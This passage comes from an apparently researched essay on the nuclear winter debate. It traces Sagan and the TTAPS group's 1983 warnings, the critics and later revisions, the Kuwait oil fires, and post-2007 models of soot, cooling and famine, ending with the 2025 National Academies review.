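- Missile defences would let too many warheads through. Optimists expected 5 to 30% to get past, which for 18,000 warheads means 900 to 5,400.

The remaining option was to cut the arsenals by more than 90%. A 90% cut would leave 1,800 warheads, near the top of Sagan's threshold range, and getting down to 500 would take a 97% cut. Sagan said that a prudent policy should assume an even lower threshold. He preferred a plan that would bring the total below the threshold by the year 2000 to one that would take until about 2020.

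The argument for cuts doesn't require an exact threshold, but the range he gave was too narrow. His highest figure was only four times his lowest, although the threshold depended on how much smoke each warhead would produce, which Livermore's scientists thought uncertain by a factor of more than ten. He admitted that the limits were rough and would shift with the choice of targets. Five hundred warheads exploding over cities would start far more fires than the same number over missile silos on the prairie.

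### Reasons for not waiting

Sagan did not explain in the essay why the public announcement came before the journal article, but he gave several reasons for urgency. Every American and Soviet leader since 1945 had made decisions about nuclear war without knowing about its climatic effects, and both countries were still adding warheads. Researchers could not settle the question by experiment, because the only real test was a nuclear war, which nobody could run "more than once". He also argued that other countries had a right to know, since India or Brazil might collapse even if no bombs fell on them.

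He linked the science to policy because he thought that knowing about nuclear winter could itself prevent a war. Borrowing an idea from the strategist Herman Kahn, he wrote that a doomsday machine is useless if the enemy doesn't know it exists. Leaders who understood that a first strike was suicidal would be less likely to order one. On this view, the findings had to be made public to deter anyone.

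This is a good reason to publicise a real danger, but it also gives the scientist a motive to sound certain, because a leader told that the effect is doubtful may not be deterred. Sagan partly resisted this motive. He wrote that the calculations "are not, and cannot be, assured prognostications", but he also claimed that there was no significant disagreement about the conclusions.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich was less careful at the Washington conference. According to *Reason*, he said there was no question that a nuclear war of "any size" would be catastrophic in the long run, and no need to "wait for more research". The first claim contradicted Sagan's threshold, which implied that a small enough war would not disrupt the climate. The *Science* paper called for more research because the effects could be so serious.

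### What a weapons laboratory found in August 1983

Lawrence Livermore, one of the US government's two nuclear-weapons laboratories, finished its own study about eleven weeks before the *Parade* article. The report was unclassified but restricted to internal use. The Department of Energy released it after a freedom-of-information request. The National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group that collects government records, published it in October 2024.

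In *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983) considered a war of about 5,300 megatons. They found that smoke could cut the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90% or more and cool land by 5 to 30 °C. They described their results as "in qualitative accord" with those of TTAPS.

The Archive's announcement leads with the 90% and the 30 °C, but the report also contains milder figures. Livermore's two-dimensional model, in which smoke spread gradually across latitudes, gave an average cooling of 5 to 10 °C over northern land, with perhaps several times more in the middle of continents. The scientists used about 208 teragrams of smoke, close to the TTAPS figure, but warned that it could be wrong by more than a factor of 10. They thought firestorms that carry smoke into the stratosphere were unlikely. They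 also assumed that rain and winds would remove smoke as they do in normal air, an assumption they called "clearly not valid", but no laboratory had a model that could do better.

Livermore, a weapons laboratory, had little reason to exaggerate the effects of nuclear war, so its agreement is useful evidence that TTAPS had identified a real danger. But the two studies were not fully independent, because Livermore started from the TTAPS analysis of fires and adjusted it. Livermore also found much less average cooling than the 35 °C drop in the TTAPS baseline, so its results supported only the general effect.

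In the internal report, government scientists expected every group to finish its work by the end of 1983 and suggested presenting the results together at a scientific meeting that December, so the report does not show that they were hiding a fear. One of the leaders, the climate scientist Michael MacCracken, described the danger at a conference in Sicily in August 1983. In *Nuclear War*, MacCracken (1983) predicted "substantial cooling" for weeks to months over most northern continents, according to Burr's summary.

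In private, MacCracken was more doubtful about the details. On 21 December, two days before *Science* published the TTAPS paper, he wrote to the National Research Council about its draft report on the same subject. He had no doubt that a major nuclear war could have very severe effects, but he complained that the draft did not describe the uncertainties consistently. He wrote of the climate that "we have so far only the very crudest indications of what will occur."

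## The accusations of exaggeration against the nuclear-winter scientists

Michael MacCracken expressed his doubts about the details of nuclear winter in a private letter. Other critics went public, and by 1986 some were calling the theory dead. These critics complained that the TTAPS scientists had used physics that was too crude, presented the worst case as their finding, and gone to the public before publishing in a journal, and that their science served a campaign for disarmament.

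### Who the critics were

Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and establish the Livermore laboratory, argued in *Nature* in August 1984 that the claims about nuclear winter were exaggerated. The same issue carried an article by the atmospheric physicist S. Fred Singer, "Is the 'nuclear winter' real?" John Maddox, the journal's editor, had already written that nuclear winter was "not yet established".

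The social scientist Brian Martin followed these exchanges and corresponded with many of the participants. In *Nuclear winter: science and politics*, Martin (1988) points out that they had taken similar positions before. Maddox had long attacked prophecies of environmental doom, Singer had disputed the danger of supersonic airliners to the ozone layer, and Teller thought that being able to fight a nuclear war helped to prevent one. On the other side, the biologist Paul Ehrlich had been warning of environmental disaster since he wrote *The Population Bomb*. Martin does not think this makes any of them wrong, but it may explain why they guessed differently where evidence was lacking.

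Two professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were harsher. The meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in January 1986 that research on nuclear winter had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". George Rathjens called the research the worst "misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember, even though he chaired the Council for a Livable World, which campaigns for arms control.

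Russell Seitz, a visiting scholar at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, gathered the complaints into an article for *The National Interest*, a conservative foreign-policy magazine, in the autumn of 1986. *The Wall Street Journal* printed a version on 5 November. In that version, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, Seitz (1986) announced that the theory had been "laid to rest" and gave Emanuel's phrase about scientific integrity as the reason. He attributed the phrase to *Nature*, which made one scientist's opinion look like the verdict of a leading journal. He credited Emanuel when he reprinted the article on his blog, in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*.

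### A "bone-dry billiard ball"

Seitz wrote that TTAPS had modelled a "bone-dry billiard ball" with no geography, winds or nights. This description is roughly accurate, though TTAPS had separately estimated how much the oceans would reduce the cooling. He compared the study's chain of assumptions to 40 coin tosses that all come up heads, which he thought about as unlikely as being dealt a royal flush. The chance of a royal flush is about one in 650,000, which is about the chance of 19 heads in a row. The chance of 40 heads is less than one in a trillion.

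The comparison to a run of heads is also misleading. A single tail ends the run, but if a city contains less fuel than TTAPS assumed, its fires make less smoke, and if it contains more, they make more. Uncertain assumptions mean that the cooling could be smaller or larger than estimated, but they do not make it almost impossible.

Scientists quickly built better models, which were a more useful test. Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider (who described the "double ethical bind") and Starley Thompson published results from a three-dimensional model on 1 March 1984, in the same issue of *Nature* as Maddox's "not yet established" article. Scouras and colleagues count 11 comprehensive studies in the eight years after the TTAPS paper, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia. The new models added more detailed geography, better treatment of rain, and the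 sunlight reflected by snow and ice. Many predicted less cooling than TTAPS had, but most still predicted serious effects around the world.

Two large assessments appeared in 1985. The National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* stressed the uncertainties. According to Seitz, the phrase "nuclear winter" appears nowhere in its 193 pages, although the press release called nuclear winter a "clear possibility". The other assessment came from the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international body whose authors tried to avoid both "minimum" and "worst case" assumptions. According to Martin, their main conclusion was that a nuclear war might kill more people in countries outside the war than in those fighting it, mostly through starvation.

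The estimates of cooling came down. Seitz reports that in February 1986 Schneider told a meeting at NASA's Ames laboratory that after a severe 6,500-megaton war, July temperatures in the middle of the United States might be a little above 50 °F (10 °C). July there normally averages about 24 °C, so the implied cooling is roughly 14 °C.

| Estimate | Cooling | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983, as calculated | About 35 °C | Average over northern land, without oceans |
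| TTAPS, 1983, allowing for oceans | About 25 °C inland, 10 °C on coasts | Northern land |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 10 to 20 °C | Northern land |
| Schneider, February 1986 | Up to about 14 °C | Central United States in July |
| TTAPS, 1990 | 10 to 20 °C | Northern mid-latitudes in midsummer |
| Rathjens, 1990 | About 9 °C | Northern Hemisphere in midsummer |

The TTAPS group published its reassessment, *Climate and Smoke*, in *Science* in January 1990. Malcolm Browne reported it in the *New York Times* under the headline "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back", in an article that Seitz reprints in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*. Richard Turco told Browne that the group had been right about the basic physics but that the size of the effects had been "moderated somewhat".

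Whether "somewhat" is fair depends on which earlier figure is used for comparison. Browne gives the 1983 prediction as a cooling of 15 to 25 °C, which must allow for the oceans. The midpoint of the new range is a quarter lower than the midpoint of that one. But the figure that made nuclear winter famous was an average land temperature of −23 °C, about 35 °C below normal, and the new midpoint is less than half that cooling. The critics were therefore right that the one-dimensional model had made the cooling look much too large, at least in the version most people heard.

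Some of them thought the new estimates were still too high. Richard Small, of the research company Pacific-Sierra, had used blueprints and other records to add up everything in American buildings that could burn. He put the maximum for the United States at 1,475 teragrams and thought Europe and the Soviet Union each had less. That would make the total for all three less than 4,425 teragrams, while Turco assumed 5,075. Rathjens got his 9 °C by putting Small's latest smoke figures into a standard model.

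### "Nuclear autumn"

Thompson and Schneider (1986) presented the milder results in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, which appeared that summer in *Foreign Affairs*, the journal that had published Sagan's essay two and a half years earlier. They wrote that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original hypothesis now had a "vanishingly low level of probability", and they thought "nuclear autumn" was a better name for the likely effects. Seitz wrote "By June 1986 it was over" and then quoted their sentence about probability.

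Thompson and Schneider had rejected the idea that the cold would threaten humanity everywhere, but they still expected a large war to disrupt the climate. Martin reports that they resisted the claim that they had rejected the basic points about nuclear winter. In 1990 Schneider told Browne that a war in late spring or summer might have a significant effect on temperature, while one in late autumn or winter would have no appreciable effect. He would still "call it nuclear fall, not winter", but he had no major quarrel with the TTAPS figures because they had "more or less converged with ours".

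Seitz made the new results sound almost pleasant. He wrote that the worst case was now warmer than the cool months in Palm Beach, but the coolest month there averages about 19 °C, well above Schneider's figure. He also wrote that nuclear winter was hardly distinguishable from the coolest days of summer, but a whole July of such days would be disastrous for farmers. Schneider's figure implies a fall of up to about 14 °C, which by Sagan's figures could be enough to end American wheat and corn production.

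The amount of smoke was also uncertain. In the same month as Seitz's newspaper article, *Nature* published *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), which found that the published estimates allowed for climate effects ranging from fairly minor to massive. So nobody in 1986 had good grounds for calling nuclear winter either established or disproved.

### The worst case

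Martin found that the TTAPS paper and its companion in *Science*, in which Ehrlich, Sagan and 18 other scientists described the biological effects, repeatedly stressed the worst outcomes. TTAPS tested many war scenarios but gave no detailed military reason for any of them, and most of the scenarios produced enough smoke or dust for a nuclear winter. Scenarios with a wider range of smoke amounts would have shown how much the result depended on the choice of targets.

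The scenario of a 100-megaton war aimed entirely at cities misled people most. Seitz quotes Sagan describing a war of that size as "a pure tactical war, in Europe, say". But in a tactical war, armies use nuclear weapons mainly against each other. Martin thought that any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn few cities and probably cause little cooling.

Later works also discounted or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold for nuclear winter, on which Sagan had based his case for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. Martin lists among them the SCOPE volume, which Turco and Thomas Ackerman of the TTAPS group co-wrote.

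Ehrlich's group based their conclusions on a war of 10,000 megatons, twice the size of the TTAPS baseline. MacCracken gave Martin a partly innocent explanation. An early draft of TTAPS had used 10,000 megatons as its baseline. After other scientists commented, TTAPS corrected a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke and halved the size of the war. The two changes cancelled out, so the baseline war had the same effects as before, and the 10,000-megaton war became the "severe" case. The biologists kept the larger war, which they considered plausible, and said openly that they had chosen it because it mattered for policy.

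The biologists also raised the possibility of human extinction, but only in the summary and conclusion. Martin complains that they never explained how everyone would die. He suggests Tasmania as a counterexample, because it is an island in the Southern Hemisphere, where the cooling would be smaller, and it has plenty of hydroelectric power and enough sheep to help a modest population through a failed harvest. The biologists also ignored the possibility that people in rich countries could make their food last much longer by eating grain instead of feeding it to animals.

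Sagan gave extinction more prominence than the evidence justified. The World (2016) quotes him as saying that it "would be a real possibility". Seitz noticed that a passage Sagan (1983) quoted in *Foreign Affairs* from the companion paper in *Science*, then in press, did not appear in the published version. According to the passage, almost any realistic nuclear war between the superpowers was likely to cause an extinction at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Sagan may have quoted an earlier draft in good faith, but strategists went on citing a claim that his co-authors had not published. Turco told Browne in 1990 that he had never believed nuclear winter alone could wipe out humanity, and called this "a speculation of others, including Carl Sagan".

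Martin thinks the two sides disagreed partly about what needed to be proved. TTAPS and Ehrlich's group wanted to show that a catastrophe was possible. Their critics wanted to know what was most likely, and expected them to show that nuclear winter would happen. By the cost-loss rule, scientists were right to study the worst cases. But readers needed to know which results were worst cases, and the tables and abstracts that most of them relied on seldom made this clear. The critics supported this accusation better than the other three.

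### Peer review and the disputed quotations

Critics were also right that the publicity came first, as Sagan intended. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, he believed that science alone would not convince policymakers the danger was real, and he told colleagues planning a space probe that he would do little for them for the next year or so.

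Seitz went further and said that TTAPS had avoided ordinary peer review by presenting their work to a chosen few at a closed meeting. TTAPS defended the review in a letter to *The Wall Street Journal*. Seitz weakened his own case when he wrote that the passage about the dinosaurs had "failed to pass peer review", since this implies that *Science* had reviewed at least the companion paper. His complaint about the data was stronger. TTAPS had set out the details of their model in 136 pages, which the *Science* paper listed only as "in preparation", and Seitz wrote that these were still unpublished three years later. Other scientists could build their own models, but the original was harder to check without those pages.

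Seitz quoted several famous scientists to show that they had private doubts. Martin wrote to ask them whether the quotations were accurate. Seitz had quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson as calling the TTAPS paper "an absolutely atrocious piece of science". Dyson replied that he did not believe he had ever said it, but could not prove this. Richard Feynman, who had supposedly doubted that the TTAPS authors knew what they were talking about, could not remember his exact words. Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had said "humbug". Victor Weisskopf did not remember saying "the science is terrible", but thought he might have called it "unreliable", which was still his opinion. He also considered nuclear winter "rather plausible".

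The TTAPS scientists were careless about quotations too. Seitz had reported, citing Kosta Tsipis of MIT, that a Soviet scientist at the review meeting of April 1983 told the modellers they were "playing with toys". The TTAPS letter said that the remark "was never made" and that Tsipis denied the whole story. But Tsipis explained in a memo that a Soviet scientist had criticised the use of climate models during a discussion of one-dimensional ones. Tsipis thought Seitz had wrongly extended the criticism to three-dimensional models. He and Sagan had agreed on a simpler denial because newspaper readers would not follow the distinction, and Sagan's published letter simplified it further. Seitz told Martin that he had a recording of Tsipis and had not confused the two kinds of model.

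Turco also attacked Seitz personally. In an unpublished letter to *The National Interest*, he called Seitz "actually a stock investment consultant" who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed paper. Martin found that Seitz had a Harvard appointment, had previously been a director of technology assessment at an investment firm, and had been the main author of peer-reviewed work. The TTAPS scientists contrasted his record with their own, which included a prize from the American Physical Society. These credentials were irrelevant to how much smoke burning cities would produce. The TTAPS scientists also argued that other groups' studies had confirmed their original claims, which was true of the direction of the effect.

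### Motives on both sides

Seitz's most serious charge was that the TTAPS authors had designed their study to promote disarmament. Singer later made the same accusation in an account for the Independent Institute, where he called nuclear winter "politics disguised as science".

Martin thinks that the revival of the peace movement in the early 1980s led *Ambio* to plan the special issue in which Paul Crutzen and John Birks first wrote about the smoke. The revival also made journalists more receptive. However, the two chemists had set out to calculate damage to the ozone layer, found little damage, and then happened to think of the fires, which suggests that they had not chosen their conclusion in advance. Political interests may also have delayed the discovery, since military scientists had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for decades without pursuing the question of smoke.

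Keeping science and politics apart became harder once the results were public. The organisers of the 1983 Washington conference had ruled out any discussion of policy. When the campaigner Ralph Nader asked whether a country that struck first would be committing suicide, Sagan said that this was a policy area and he did not want to discuss it at length. Pressed again, he answered the policy question in terms of hypothetical countries. He said that if "Nation A" made an effective first strike on "Nation B", A would probably have "committed suicide" even if B never fired back.

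The critics had political interests too. Teller had spent his career promoting nuclear weapons. Seitz wanted NATO to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first in a European war, and he warned that Soviet propagandists were exploiting nuclear winter to weaken the alliance. The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for research on nuclear effects, shared this worry enough to pay for a report on it, *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure 1986).

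Some accounts also connect Seitz with the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that physicists founded in 1984 to defend President Reagan's plan for missile defences. According to bleu255's *1986 The National Interest fall issue with Russell Seitz*, the institute partly funded his article, and he was a cousin of Frederick Seitz, one of its founders. This web page is weak evidence for the funding, and the note at the end of the newspaper version mentions only Harvard. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway give the institute a large role and present the attack on nuclear winter as a forerunner of later campaigns against climate science. If they are right about the motives, the critics' claims need careful checking, but their main scientific claim, that the first estimates of cooling were too high, has held up.

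The most useful evidence comes from people whose findings went against their interests, as those of Livermore's scientists did in 1983. Rathjens wanted arms control but still accused the TTAPS scientists of misleading the public. Schneider, who had done more than most scientists to warn people about the climate, helped lower the estimates. The Defense Nuclear Agency and the Department of Energy paid for some of the later studies, most of which still found significant global effects. Together, this evidence suggests the danger was real but smaller than TTAPS first announced.

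Most hawks and doves took the nuclear-winter findings as support for what they already wanted. In 1985 the Department of Defense told Congress that the possible effects on the climate only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which it intended to do by keeping a strong deterrent. It refused to rely on fear of a nuclear winter to restrain Soviet leaders. Rueter and Kalil found in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* that hawks used the findings to argue for missile defences and less environmentally damaging weapons, while doves used them to argue for arms control or disarmament.

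### The oil fires of Kuwait

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces threatened to set fire to the oil wells of occupied Kuwait. Sagan and Turco calculated what the smoke would do, using methods they had developed to study nuclear winter. Their central idea was self-lofting, the tendency of smoke to rise as sunlight heats it.

On 22 January Sagan appeared on ABC's *Nightline*. Discover (1992) quotes him as saying the effects would be "very similar" to those of the volcano Tambora, whose 1815 eruption caused the "year without a summer" and widespread hunger. For South Asia, he said, this "seems to be in the cards". He spoke for about two minutes. Turco later complained that in such interviews "all the contingencies get dropped out".

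Eight days later, the two scientists published a longer version of their warning in the Los Angeles Times, *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), and restored some of the caveats. They wrote that the smoke might cover all of South Asia and "perhaps" 20% to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere. They admitted, "we cannot be certain", but said the danger to the food supply of hundreds of millions of people was likely enough to affect war plans. They also correctly dismissed the fear that carbon dioxide from the fires would noticeably add to global warming.

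The nuclear-winter scientists were not predicting that the Kuwait fires would cause a nuclear winter. Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that the disruption would be "far less serious". The Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) nevertheless wrote that, according to Sagan's article in the *Los Angeles Times*, the fires could demonstrate the nuclear-winter theory. Sagan's article never mentions the theory.

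Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells and other oil facilities on fire, and crews put out the last of them on 6 November. In May and June, scientists flew two research aircraft through the smoke. Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, reported that the smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight in parts of the Gulf. But they never found it above 6 kilometres, less than half as high as the base of the stratosphere there, and its effects outside the region were small.

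| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Turco | Smoke over South Asia and perhaps much of the hemisphere; failed harvests | Little smoke outside the Gulf region; the monsoon came |
| Singer, on *Nightline* | Smoke rises about 900 metres and rains out in three to five days | Smoke rose as high as 6 kilometres but probably lasted only days |
| Richard Small | Most smoke rises only about 3 kilometres | Correct for most of it |
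| British and German modellers | Local cooling, no effect on the monsoon | Close to what happened |
| Larry Flak, a drilling engineer | At worst, 1 to 2 million barrels burn each day | About 4.6 million barrels a day |

Flak, whose forecast appears in the Los Angeles Times' *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded*, was right to expect no global disaster but greatly underestimated the fires. Singer underestimated the height of the smoke but was right that it would not last, which mattered more. The local effects were severe. Discover reports that temperatures in Kuwait were at times 20 °F (11 °C) below normal and that Bahrain had its coldest May on record.

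Hobbs and Radke give several reasons why the smoke did so little harm elsewhere. The fires produced only about a twentieth of the soot in some worst-case predictions. Stable layers of air over the desert trapped the smoke, and although sunlight heated it strongly, the heat did not lift it very high. The particles also attracted water, so clouds and rain could remove them quickly.

### What the oil fires can test

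Burning oil wells differ from burning cities in how high their smoke can rise and how much of it they produce. The wells were spread over large oilfields, and each made its own plume. A city on fire may become a firestorm, in which the heat of many fires combines and drives the smoke much higher. The wells put out about 12,000 tonnes of particles a day when the aircraft measured them. Even if they had continued at that rate from late February until November, the total would have been about 3 teragrams, or little more than 1% of the smoke in the TTAPS baseline war.

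Turco had a point when he told *Discover* that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant". But he and Sagan had applied the same theory of self-lofting to Kuwait, and if the smoke had risen as they expected, they could reasonably have counted that as evidence for the theory. The failed prediction should therefore count somewhat against their methods, though less than a failed test with a burning city would.

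The 1990 TTAPS reassessment assumed that 3 to 10% of burning oil would turn into soot, with an average of 6%. Hobbs and Radke measured less than 1% from the combined well fires. They thought pools of burning oil were a better guide to a nuclear war, and two such pools gave 1.6% and 2.8%. Oil supplied about 34% of the soot in the 1990 calculation. If the average of the two pools, 2.2%, is right, oil's contribution falls to about 12% of the original total. The correction is worth making, but it leaves about 78% of the soot.

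Another measurement was evidence against the charge of exaggeration. The smoke was paler than scientists had expected from oil, but it still absorbed slightly more of the light it intercepted than the recent nuclear-winter studies assumed for smoke from cities.

Sagan later included Kuwait in a list of his mistakes. He had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia, but this did not happen. In *The Demon-Haunted World*, he wrote, "I did not sufficiently stress the uncertainty of the calculations". This is a fair description of what he said on *Nightline*. The newspaper article did mention uncertainty, but not that other experts disagreed. According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, the British Meteorological Office and MacCracken's group at Livermore had concluded that the smoke would probably have little effect on global temperatures.

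## What research since 2007 says about nuclear winter

Few scientists worked on nuclear winter after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Research revived in 2007, when a group that included Richard Turco and Brian Toon, two of the five TTAPS authors, asked whether a much smaller war could also cool the planet. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock and colleagues (2007) imagined a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-size bombs over the other's cities. The total yield of 1.5 megatons was less than 0.03% of the world's nuclear arsenal. They calculated that the fires would put 5 teragrams of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the globe by about 1.25 °C.

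This is far milder than the nuclear winter predicted in 1983, but it would last longer. TTAPS had expected land temperatures to stay below freezing for three months. In the newer models, sunlight heats the soot and it rises high into the stratosphere, so the cooling lasts for years. Mills and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* that the soot there would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its original mass. Average surface temperatures would be the lowest in 1,000 years, frosts would shorten growing seasons by up to 40 days, and the hot soot would cause the loss of 20 to 50% of the ozone over populated areas.

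In 2019 Joshua Coupe and his colleagues modelled a war between the United States and Russia that produces 150 teragrams of soot. A conference abstract, *New Nuclear Winter Simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model 4*, reports that in these simulations farming regions in the middle of continents stay below freezing even in summer. An older NASA climate model gave slightly more cooling.

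### From cold to famine

*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reports that 5 teragrams of soot would reduce the world's harvest of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. In 2022 Lili Xia and her colleagues combined climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock for amounts of soot from 5 to 150 teragrams. Famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion people after the smaller wars, and about 6 billion would die of hunger after the largest.

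The 6 billion figure depends on what people do as well as on the weather. Xia's group assumed that international trade stops, that people eat half the livestock in the first year, and that half of the crops grown for animal feed go to people instead. They also assumed that each country gives a full ration to as many people as it can, and they counted everyone else as starving.

The trade assumption matters most for countries that import food. Suppose a country grows 60% of what it eats and its harvest falls by 12%. Leaving livestock aside, it can now feed about 53% of its people. By this calculation, the other 47% starve. The end of trade accounts for 40 of those percentage points and the cold for 7.

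Other researchers have assumed that trade continues and that people quickly move crops and develop new foods such as seaweed. Florian Jehn reviews this work in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Existential Crunch, 2026) and reports that such measures might prevent many or even all of the deaths. But he also cites research showing that even a smaller war would severely disrupt trade. Xia's estimates leave out radioactive fallout, ultraviolet damage, and the loss of fertiliser, fuel and transport, all of which would make hunger worse. The 6 billion figure assumes that countries stop trading and adapt very little, and nobody knows how likely that is.

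### The same war without a winter

All these results start from an assumed mass of soot high in the atmosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to calculate that mass. They simulated the fireball, fire and rising smoke from the same war between India and Pakistan, then ran a climate model. The fires made about 3.7 teragrams of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. They found only slight cooling, limited to the first five years, and no nuclear winter.

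Mills's group and the Los Alamos group used the same climate model, so the model cannot explain the difference between their results. When the Los Alamos scientists put 5 teragrams of soot at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, they got about as much cooling as the earlier studies had.

Hess (2020) compares the two groups' assumptions in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*. Mills's group based its 5 teragrams of soot on estimates of the fuel in cities, assumed that rain would remove 20% at the start, and placed the rest in the upper part of the weather layer. In its simulation, sunlight lifted 60 to 70% of it into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. In the Los Alamos simulation, only about 5% of the soot initially rose above 12 kilometres. The groups differed by about a third in the mass of soot and by more than a factor of ten in the share that rose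 high enough to matter.

Although the masses of soot were similar, the assumptions behind them also differed. The Los Alamos scientists assumed much less fuel, but they assumed that all the carbon in it turned into soot. They later said that the second assumption had overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100.

Small changes in these assumptions can make the predicted nuclear winter almost disappear. A hundred Hiroshima-size fires would cover about 1,300 square kilometres. For illustration, the table uses a round figure of 2% for the share of burned material that becomes soot. It shows how much soot would get high enough to affect the climate if 5% of it rose that far, as in the Los Alamos study, or 80%, as Mills's group assumed.

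| Fuel burned per square metre | Soot made | High soot if 5% rises | High soot if 80% rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 0.26 teragrams | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 40 kg | 1.0 teragrams | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 160 kg | 4.2 teragrams | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 240 kg | 6.2 teragrams | 0.3 | 5.0 |

The largest result is nearly 400 times the smallest, although the number of bombs and the burned area are the same. TTAPS had the same problem with its chain of multiplications.

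### How much would burn

Toon's group estimated that the 50 leading targets in India and Pakistan contain between 126 and 945 kilograms of fuel per square metre. They based this on population density and on fuel figures for richer countries, which they halved. TTAPS had assumed 30 kilograms in the outer parts of cities, and estimates for Hamburg, which burned in a firestorm in 1943, run from 120 to 470. The 2007 study therefore assumes even more smoke per megaton than the 1983 scenario of an attack on cities, which critics had found unrealistic.

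The Los Alamos group based its simulation on a suburb of Atlanta with about 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre. They chose it because they had good data for it and thought satellite images showed that South Asian cities were mostly concrete. Hess adds that Los Alamos, as a weapons laboratory, was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. Robock, Toon and a colleague objected in 2019 that a fire needs at least 40 kilograms per square metre to become a firestorm, so the simulation could not have produced one.

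In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos scientists agreed that they had not simulated a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in cities built of concrete. They said the blast would knock buildings down and the rubble would smother the fire in the middle, leaving a ring of flames around it. When they reran the simulation with more fuel, 40 kilograms per square metre doubled the soot, but 720 kilograms increased it only sixfold because the fire ran short of oxygen. If the same 5% of the soot rose above 12 kilometres, a sixfold increase would put about 1.2 teragrams there, a quarter of what Robock's group assumed.

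The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are little help in predicting how modern cities would burn. Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not, probably because of Nagasaki's hills. Hiroshima's houses were also mostly wooden, while modern cities have more concrete. Nobody has surveyed how much plastic, furniture and cladding modern cities contain, or how well it burns under rubble.

### How high the soot would rise

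Robock and his co-authors' stronger objection was that the Los Alamos group had simulated the smoke in dry air. Dry air expands as it rises and cools by about 10 °C per kilometre. The surrounding air gets colder by only about 6 °C per kilometre, so the smoke loses about 4 °C of its extra warmth with each kilometre it climbs. To rise from 1 kilometre to the tropical stratosphere, at about 15 kilometres, it would have to start at least 56 °C warmer than its surroundings. In simulations, smoke from a firestorm starts only about 20 to 30 °C warmer, so in dry air it should stop at 6 to 9 kilometres, or lower if it mixes with cooler air.

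In moist air, water vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat, which keeps the smoke rising, as in a thunderstorm. Smoke from wildfires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere this way in 2017. The Los Alamos scientists replied that the same clouds make rain, which might remove more of the smoke than the 20% that Mills's group assumed. They agreed that the question needed more research. Leaving out moisture probably made their estimate of how high the smoke would rise too low, but adding it would not necessarily put 5 teragrams in the stratosphere.

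The two groups also disagree about how much of the fire needs to be simulated. The Los Alamos simulation covered only the first 40 minutes, while the firestorms of the Second World War burned for hours. The Los Alamos scientists argue that paper and other thin materials burn first and produce most of the soot that can rise high into the atmosphere, while furniture smoulders later with less heat to lift its smoke.

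### A second weapons laboratory

Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, the weapons laboratory whose 1983 study had broadly agreed with TTAPS, then simulated the same war with their own models in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). They simulated individual plumes of smoke and fed the results into a climate model. When the fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate did not change. When they burned 160 kilograms, soot reached the stratosphere and the Earth cooled. ZME Science reports cooling of 1 to 1.5 °C, about the same as Robock's group had found in 2007.

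The effect on sunlight lasted about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. The result at 160 kilograms also assumes that all 100 bombs start firestorms like those of the Second World War. If only half did, as in the two nuclear attacks of 1945, there would be roughly half as much soot. The Livermore study is the most useful of the three because it varied the fuel and showed that either group could be right about the climate, depending on which city burns.

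### What the National Academies concluded

A National Academies committee reviewed the subject at Congress's request and reported in June 2025. The committee, which did no modelling of its own, judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how a war would be fought, how cities would burn and how societies would respond. According to Ross (2025) in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an article in *Arms Control Today*, the main point of agreement in the research is that a large mass of smoke in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet. Scientists disagree about whether a war would put that much smoke there.

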